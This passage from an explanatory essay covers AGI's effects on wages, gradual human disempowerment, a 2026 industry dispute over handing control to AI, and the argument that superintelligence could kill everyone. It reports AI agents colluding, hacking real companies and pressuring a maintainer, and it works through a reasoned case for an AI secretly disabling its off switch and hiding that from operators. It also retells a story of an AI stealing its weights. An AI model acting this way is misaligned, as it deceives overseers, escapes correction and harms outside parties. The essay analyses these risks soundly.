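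The supply of computing power also affects how suddenly people lose their jobs. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each task only when they can afford to, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If it is plentiful and companies lack only a good enough algorithm, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. People whose last scarce skill is automated then take an abrupt pay cut, while those whose work AI cannot yet do temporarily earn much more.

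### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine that transition more closely. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them and suppose that machines master ever harder ones. Output needs all the tasks, and plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. With the settings they use, and as long as labour is scarce, output is

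Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

In this equation, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital, such as machines, computers and buildings, L is the number of workers, and A is productivity. At the start, machines can do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income. The table shows what happens if machines learn to do more while the amount of capital stays the same:

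| Tasks machines can do | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Wages reach their lowest point when machines still cannot do 18 percent of tasks. By then there are more workers than those tasks need, so some have to work alongside machines on automated tasks, where a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

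The owners of capital would respond by buying more machines, though, which makes people scarce again and raises wages. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment, whose outcome depends on speed. In one scenario, there is an endless supply of ever harder tasks, and the share that machines can't do shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. With their settings, wages eventually grow by 2 percent a year if that share shrinks by 1 percent, and by 18 percent a year if it shrinks by 9 percent. If it shrinks by 15 percent, wage growth falls back to 6 percent, and above 18 percent wages collapse. The numbers depend on the chosen settings, but they show that workers can gain from faster automation up to a point, beyond which they lose all those gains.

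If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulated this over 20 years and over five years, because Hinton had said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year version, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so workers get no early warning from their pay. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years. In another scenario, AI automates a large block of work quickly but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

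In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by almost two thirds, while Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. The results differ because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that uses only human labour, whereas Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which workers already have machines. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before, so AGI can't make them poorer on average. He acknowledges that this argument fails if people need other scarce resources that AI also uses. In Korinek and Suh's model, people working without capital would earn 36 on the scale in the table, which is exactly the wage to which everyone falls. Workers never earn less than they would without machines, but today they earn much more than that because they have machines to work with, and in an AGI economy they would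 have to compete for them.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

People who expect jobs to survive often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 100 parts or check 20 contracts, while a person can design one part or check two contracts. In the time it takes to check one contract, the machine could design five parts, but the person could design only half of one. So it is efficient for the person to check contracts, and an employer gains by hiring them.

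But the employer will not pay more for two contracts than the machine would cost, and the machine checks two contracts in a tenth of an hour. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the person can earn at most $1 an hour, or $40 for a 40-hour week. If rent and food cost $300 a week, the person has a job but can't live on it. As machine time gets cheaper, the most the person can earn also falls, to ten cents an hour if machine time costs $1 an hour.

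Comparative advantage explains why people would still have something to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage or a kind of work that AI doesn't also do. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, as AI would be, the larger partner makes both of the goods they trade and its costs set the prices.

The worker in the example might still get by if AI made food and housing very cheap. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit people's losses. But if data centre operators can outbid tenants for land and electricity, cheap software won't make either more affordable for tenants.

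### Work that might stay human

Some jobs could survive because people want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. A government could also slow automation deliberately. In their simulation, wages then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up nearly all the output it could have had. Rival countries would not have to slow down too. The preference for human workers may also fade. People might come to think it wrong to leave a defendant's fate to a biased and inconsistent human judge if an AI judge was demonstrably fairer.

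Physical work may last longer than office work. Moravec observed that things people find effortless, such as seeing or walking over rough ground, can be harder for machines than arithmetic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's equations. It finds that workers can keep a positive share of income even if computing power grows without limit, as long as people still do some essential physical tasks. If AI designs a thousand times as many buildings and only people can build them, builders become very valuable. But former office workers would also want these jobs, which would hold down pay until there was enough capital to employ them all.

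How long this protection lasts depends on how soon robots can do physical work, and the economists mostly assume an answer. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) assumes that machines that can do all cognitive work "will soon perform any physical work as well." Robots are still a long way from that. Erdil's laundry-folding robot is only a forecast for 2027, and plumbing is much less predictable than folding laundry. If robots could build more robots, as in Altman's hypothetical, their numbers would no longer be a limit, but they would first need the necessary skills.

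Checking AI's work could also remain a human job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people will be missed, because as AI output becomes cheap, the human effort needed to verify it becomes the limit on growth. People would move towards deciding what to make, checking the results and accepting liability for them. METR's finding that models design poor evaluations supports this for now. But Restrepo's first assumption covers all work, including checking. The reply therefore holds only if people stay better at checking or if others insist on a human signature, which would keep some people employed but perhaps not many.

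Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms. The definition makes the dispute clearer, because anyone who thinks that people will keep their place in the economy has to name a task that will remain essential and that affordable machines will remain unable to do.

### An economic singularity and how to detect one

The two models also differ on whether full automation would lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense. When AI does the science as well as the production, the economy in Restrepo's model grows at the rate g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing power and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If g is 30 percent a year and β is 1, the economy grows by 60 percent a year, which is extraordinarily fast but finite. Korinek and Suh find that output can become infinite at a definite date if enough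 of both research and production is automated. In their model, output is reinvested in capital, which produces still more output, while Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. Korinek and Suh add that shortages of land, minerals or energy would probably end such growth. Even in their scenario without AGI, such a shortage makes wages peak after about ten years.

In work first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching "economic singularity" in ordinary statistics. If computers and software can easily replace labour, productivity growth should accelerate and capital's share of income should rise. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, so his work is more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging the state of the economy in 2026.

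Labour's share of income is the most useful of these measures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has stayed at about 60 percent in the United States for more than a century. In the table above, an increase in machines' share of tasks from 61 to 70 percent cuts labour's share by 20 percentage points, so full automation could hardly get far without showing up in the national accounts. But the statistic describes the recent past, and an economy could look normal until shortly before the change, as it does in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario.

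American employment figures are harder to interpret. A company can respond to AI by leaving posts unfilled, without laying anyone off or recording the reason. Companies also hire fewer people when interest rates rise, or when they hired too many a few years before. A decline in office jobs is therefore consistent with replacement by AI but doesn't prove it. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar companies that had and hadn't adopted AI, or from finding that the lost jobs were the ones AI does well. Todd's review of forecasts found no large effect of AI on employment by the summer of 2026. That counts against the claim that AI has already replaced workers on a large scale, but is little help in predicting employment in 2030.

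### Who would share the proceeds

An economy that no longer needs workers could still support them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* suggests giving them "a small sliver" of its rapidly rising output. If workers started with 60 percent of output, and output grew by 18 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, then after 20 years just over 2 percent of it would equal everything they earned at the start. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, whose returns belong to everyone.

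Paying for this would be easy, but people would need a lasting way to make governments or owners pay. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would have one. Their argument that the result could be gradual disempowerment has roughly these premises:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately and partly because they can't function without human labour and thought.
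2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, even if they would rather not.
4. As their need for people declines, so does people's ability to influence them.
5. Losses of influence in one area weaken people in the others, until they can't reverse the process.

In today's economy, anyone with a little money can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and customers have money because they are paid for their own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. If wages disappear, companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a competitor that lets AI make its investments and choose its suppliers. People also stop training for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes them easier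 to replace.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted a productive workforce had to educate it, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies could do the same. Even a dictator needs police to follow orders, and they sometimes refuse. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove that check, along with the threat of revolution.

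Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them on to one another, that limit disappears. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

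These losses could reinforce one another. If a government replaced lost wages with a monthly payment to everyone, people would no longer be poor, but their political position would be weaker because they would depend on the government for money and it would no longer need their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI could spend their growing wealth on lobbying against limits to automation.

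Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be healthier and richer than ever but have little say over where society goes. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are flourishing artistically but remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure even basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. They think this could end in extinction. Extinction is much less certain, since a very rich economy would need only a tiny part of its resources to keep people alive.

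### Ownership, votes and good advice

One objection is that people would own the machines, and shareholders can control a factory without working in it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on income from capital, but they expect owners to leave more and more decisions to AI that works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Ownership also depends on courts and police, and states have seized property before. The objection is stronger for the next decade than for the long run, because laws already protect shareholders and powerful people have strong reasons to defend those laws. It is weaker for the many people who own little, because they would have to rely on the owners' generosity or their own votes.

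Votes and constitutions might preserve people's influence. Pensioners already live partly on public money and do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil. Both examples suggest that institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its citizens' work, even if that dependence helped create them. But pensioners live in countries whose armies, offices and tax revenues still depend on other people, often their own children, and Norwegians still work. No country has been in a situation where almost nobody's work is needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in form while politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones.

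People could also use AI to protect themselves. An AI that was on their side could explain a complicated law or warn that the next step would be hard to reverse. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued in a 2025 interview with Wiblin that people would lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Each system could serve its own company or ministry faithfully while competition among these organizations produced a result that nobody wanted. A warning would not help a company that had to automate or go bankrupt. But aligned and very capable AI might also help companies and governments negotiate limits that they would all accept and could verify. The paper does not settle whether it could do so before people had lost too much influence, which is the hardest question for the theory.

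*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and stable trade, so if economic and political institutions decayed badly enough, they might stop supporting the industry that was undermining them. That would make permanent disempowerment less likely, though people would have to live through the breakdown.

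The theory explains how control could pass to AI without a takeover, but it gives neither a date nor a probability. It rests mainly on historical comparisons and incentives that are already visible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a related fear, imagining that in "five or 10 or 20 years" nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Losing that understanding would be harmful, but it would lead to permanent disempowerment only if people also couldn't shut down or replace the systems.

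### The dispute of November 2026

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to give up control largely by accident, but some people in the AI industry have considered doing it deliberately. Drawing on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. They reportedly reason that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, if AI also becomes better than people at preventing disasters and curing diseases, refusing to hand over those decisions would lead to avoidable deaths.

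Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

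Leaders of rival companies rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", Castro reports. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had spoken in October about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball notes that he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI.

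Amodei answered within hours that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism.

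The leaders all say that AI should not govern, but they all sell systems that do more and more of what people used to do. Amodei's distinction is sensible for a car or a drug. It is much less clear in government, because governing consists largely of tasks such as drafting regulations, deciding whom to audit, ranking hospital projects and writing advice for ministers. Governments could give each of these tasks to AI on the grounds that AI does it better, without any parliament voting to let AI rule. This is the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and a rule against handing over government would not stop it unless someone also decided which tasks had to stay with people.

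Amodei did think it might make sense to slow or stop automation where it threatened severe job losses, or where AI was building its successors without adequate human supervision. The second case affects his own company most. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code in September. The newspaper notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

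Critics doubted that the denial settled much. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) finds it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. The estimate is weak evidence, since Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). That essay does describe an employee of a leading AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over everyone. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it better than everyone's death and saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

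Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwanted but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building it. Whether or not he is right, a practical way to test a company's promise that people will stay in control is to ask whether they could take a task back from AI. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations can return to human schedulers as long as it still employs some who know how. Once the last of them has retired and the hospital has twice as many patients as people could schedule, its managers may still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but they will be very reluctant to do so.

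## The argument that superintelligent AI would kill or overpower everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a superintelligence would take control without people agreeing to hand it over. If anyone builds one with methods remotely like today's, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They are sure that somebody will build one eventually, but Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they spend little time on when. In *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same position, MIRI writes that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

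The argument has six main premises:

1. People can build AI far more intelligent than themselves.
2. Such an AI would pursue goals.
3. Its intelligence would not ensure that its goals were good.
4. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere.
5. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
6. In a conflict with humanity, the AI would win.

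Good's argument supports the first premise. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, rejects it for the foreseeable future. He argues that today's systems get better at objectives people set for them, which is very different from inventing a new framework such as calculus. He calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. His argument is a reason to doubt that AI will soon surpass people at everything. But an AI far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning would not need to invent anything like calculus to overpower them.

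In the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe how a system behaves, without implying that it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it defends its pieces and finds another plan when its opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that any system that can complete long, difficult tasks in a changing world must be similarly persistent. Companies have good commercial reasons to build such systems. However, the danger comes from an AI that treats the cancellation of its project as another obstacle, whereas a good human contractor is persistent but stops when the client cancels.

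### Intelligence and goals

The third premise, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the score that a chess program tries to maximise, the same search that found winning moves will look for losing ones just as skilfully.

The thesis is only about what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as much as one devoted to making paper clips, so it removes one reason for optimism without showing that a bad outcome is likely.

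Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that "intelligence" has two senses in the argument. AI is supposed to surpass us because it has general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might realise that paper clips don't matter, and one with only instrumental intelligence might not be able to outwit humanity.

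The usual reply is that understanding a reason is different from acting on it. Someone can understand why a vegetarian gives up meat and still order steak. Similarly, an AI could be very good at moral philosophy and have no motive to apply it. The abilities an AI would need to outwit humanity, such as strategy and engineering, are largely instrumental. Müller and Cannon show that one can't assume a superintelligence would never reconsider its goals, but a developer could hardly rely on it to reconsider them in our favour.

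### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The fourth premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom developed the idea and connected it to catastrophe in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* follows him in concluding that most goals would give an AI reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction.

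Suppose an AI cares only about finishing a task, and it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding if nobody interferes. If there is a 20 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first, its overall chance of success falls to 76 percent. Secretly disabling the switch would raise that back to 95 percent, so the AI would prefer to do it even if it didn't fear death or dislike its operators.

Now suppose the operators might notice the tampering, and would shut the AI down at once if they did. Tampering is then worthwhile only if they have less than a 20 percent chance of noticing. An AI that can't hide what it does will leave the switch alone, as a loyal AI would, so its operators can't tell the two apart until the disloyal one becomes good enough at hiding.

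The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine how far instrumental convergence goes, asking what a perfectly rational agent with random desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance, and prefer choices that gave it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

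A simple case shows why the result is mixed. If switching an AI off leads to one outcome and leaving it on lets it choose between two others, an AI that ranks the three outcomes at random will prefer to stay on two times out of three. But if leaving it on also leads to only one outcome, it is just as likely to prefer being switched off.

Companies train AI agents to finish projects, make money and find information, and an agent can usually pursue these goals better if it keeps running and has more computing power. This makes the premise more plausible for these agents than for Gallow's, whose desires are random. *The problem* (2025), MIRI's text as republished on the forum LessWrong, warns that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. That would be decisive if training picked goals at random, but developers choose the training, so the important question is how closely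 the AI's goals match the ones they intended.

### What training produces

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's goals won't come close enough to the ones its developers intend, because developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, and nobody can look at the numbers and work out what the model will try to do in a new situation. Many different goals would produce the same good answers in training.

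Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so when food was scarce. People kept the taste and invented ice cream to satisfy it. In the same way, training that rewards helpfulness might produce a system that seeks something that only accompanied helpfulness during training. MIRI calls this a failure of "inner alignment". It distinguishes this from a failure of "outer alignment", in which the AI adopts exactly the goal its developers chose, but they chose the wrong goal.

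Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop the process, look at the result, devise tests and make changes. It also had no need to sell a useful product or obey the law. These are substantial differences, and today's models mostly behave well. Patel reports that how much we can infer from this about later models was among the main points on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed in their debate.

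Kraus thinks AI systems could also help solve the problem. Each generation might be good enough to improve the safety of the next, while being too weak or too well behaved to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods which work on AI that cannot kill everyone may fail on the first AI that can, much as a spacecraft that passes every test on Earth can fail near Mars. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp difference between the two, and suspects that they are assuming a sudden jump in intelligence. But the example of the switch works without a jump, because an AI that gradually gets better at hiding can still change its behaviour abruptly when the chance that its operators will notice falls from 21 percent to 19. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for an AI than for a bridge or an aircraft, which cannot behave differently because an inspector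 is there. This does not show that current systems are hiding anything.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned probabilities to the steps of a similar argument to estimate how likely misaligned AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He did not assume an intelligence explosion or a single dominant system. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

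| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power over people would bring | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
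| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with a large effect, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. The result changes a great deal with a few of the inputs. Someone who thinks the technical problem is twice as likely to be hard, and so puts step 3 at 80 percent, gets 10 percent. If they also put step 5 at 80 percent, they get 21 percent. Someone who puts both of those steps at 10 percent gets about 0.3 percent.

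The first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021, when the best language models could barely write a working program. But even if both were certain, Carlsmith's probabilities for the other steps would multiply to only about 10 percent. Rapid progress in AI therefore can't by itself raise his original estimate to MIRI's. An estimate of 90 percent would require the probabilities of the six steps to average more than 98 percent. Most of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure.

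In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He had called the original figure highly unstable and said he cared more about laying out the arguments than about any particular number.

Yudkowsky has long objected to estimates of this kind because multiplying many steps tends to produce a small number whatever the subject. People are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95 percent. If the right figure for each of six steps is 90 percent and a cautious person writes 80, the product falls from 53 percent to 26. People may also forget that the probability of each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it is probably quite capable and the people in charge have probably already failed at something, so step 5 should be more likely than it looks on its own.

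The list also covers only one way AI could cause disaster. AI could disempower people without a misaligned system seeking power, for example through the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, or a small group could use obedient AI to seize control. If there were three independent paths to disaster, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent. These are good reasons to treat Carlsmith's figure as an estimate for one kind of disaster. They do not show that a single confident judgement would be more accurate, since someone who doesn't work through the steps can overlook a weak one.

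### Would the AI win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later builds microscopic factories that copy themselves and covers the Earth with power plants.

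Kraus points out that almost every stage of this story could have gone differently. Better security might have stopped Sable from stealing its weights, and stricter laboratories might have prevented the pandemic. Cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system writes. Even a superintelligence might need years of experiments to develop new weapons, and it might face billions of other capable agents that did not want it to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out, because people wouldn't know how to align those systems either.

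*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including two prominent scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects everyone to have an assistant at least as intelligent as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and expects it to block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares keeping a superintelligence under control for ever to building a perpetual motion machine, because he thinks the most complex software in history would have to run for a century or more without a single bug. They agree that extinction would be unacceptable and about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

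LeCun's spam filter works only if the assistant acts in its user's interest, and whether developers can ensure that is the question in dispute. Yampolskiy demands AI without bugs, a standard that no technology meets. People don't need bug-free AI if they can notice and correct failures before they spread, but they would have to do so every time.

### Losing control and dying out

An AI that overpowered humanity would not necessarily kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a statement by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. He adds, "If that happens then most people could die," which describes the deaths of most people, not everyone, as possible rather than expected.

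Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons to expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. People might build a second superintelligence that would compete with the first. People also use land and energy, and an AI that expanded industry without limit could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. Kokotajlo expects AI takeover and human extinction by default, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, for a similar reason. According to Rodriguez's account of his views, superintelligent AI would not hate humans but could pursue its goals better without them.

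One counterargument is that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sparing people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so an AI that spread into space could leave the whole planet alone and still have nearly all of that energy. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a man with $170 billion does not give a stranger $77, although it is about the same fraction of his wealth. His example shows that the AI would need some reason to make even a tiny sacrifice. But slight concern for people might be reason enough, and a system that learned from human writing could easily have it. The AI might also want people alive for trade or study, or because it still needed them to run its power stations. None of these reasons is a strong guarantee of survival, and an AI with only slight concern for people might keep them in conditions they would hate.

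In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario could be shown to end in extinction, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people.

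The RAND researchers did not think nuclear weapons were likely to kill everyone. They could not rule out extinction through disease or the large-scale production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, but both would be immensely difficult. With disease, the AI would probably also have to deal with isolated survivors. To cause extinction, the AI would need that objective, control over important physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain it. The last requirement resembles Cotra's "self-sufficient AI population", which does not yet exist.

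RAND's study covers only methods that people already understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would say, correctly, that a superintelligence might find others, just as a modern army has weapons that no cavalry officer of 1825 could have imagined. But nobody can estimate when a weapon that nobody can describe might appear, or how likely it is, so RAND's list is a better guide for the next few years. On that evidence, extinction would take much longer and require much more machinery than a takeover, which an AI might manage with software and human helpers.

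### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, which provides some evidence about the premises. In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) report that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and to hack other companies in July. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been using an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test would be scored.

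Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models also got into real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had given them internet access. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

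A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did involve deception. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often. But when researchers asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful.

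This last finding bears on Müller and Cannon's objection, because the model could recognise that the act was wrong but did it anyway. The finding comes from only one model in one kind of test, but it is what the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect. It also counts against the hope that a more intelligent system will behave better simply because it understands ethics better.

The incidents also support the premise about training, since no developer intended the agents to behave this way. To some extent they support instrumental convergence too, since agents whose task was to do well in a test sought access, information and allies because these were useful. But investigators did not find that the agents wanted lasting power over people or had plans beyond their tasks. The tests had asked the agents to hack something, so it is less surprising that they hacked the wrong target. The damage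 was also far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth step.

Yudkowsky and colleagues see more in the events at OpenAI. They cite Patel's description of successive AI "civilizations" whose members gathered resources, chose leaders, investigated their own mortality and sometimes sacrificed themselves. The sacrifices are consistent with instrumental convergence, though not with a simple survival instinct, because an agent that protects itself only as a means to a goal can sacrifice one copy if others will keep pursuing that goal. They would also fit a system imitating the many stories of heroic sacrifice it was trained on.

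Kraus had found it implausible that society would be so inattentive to Sable's rise. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and no one suspects a rogue AI when things go wrong. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then three organisations had published investigations of much smaller failures, so Kraus was right that people would notice. But an AI trying to take over could do a lot in the months before the public found out. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the agents had been getting loose since May, OpenAI said little about it until the end of July, and the public learned only in August how serious it had been.

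Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may reflect better behaviour or only a better ability to recognise tests. This kind of awareness, in which a system knows whether it is in training or in use, is no longer hypothetical, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists it as a precondition for the danger.

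### Christiano's scenario

The most prominent warning with a timeframe came from Christiano in November 2026. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee in September, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers go ahead at full speed. Unless they slow down, he sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within that year.

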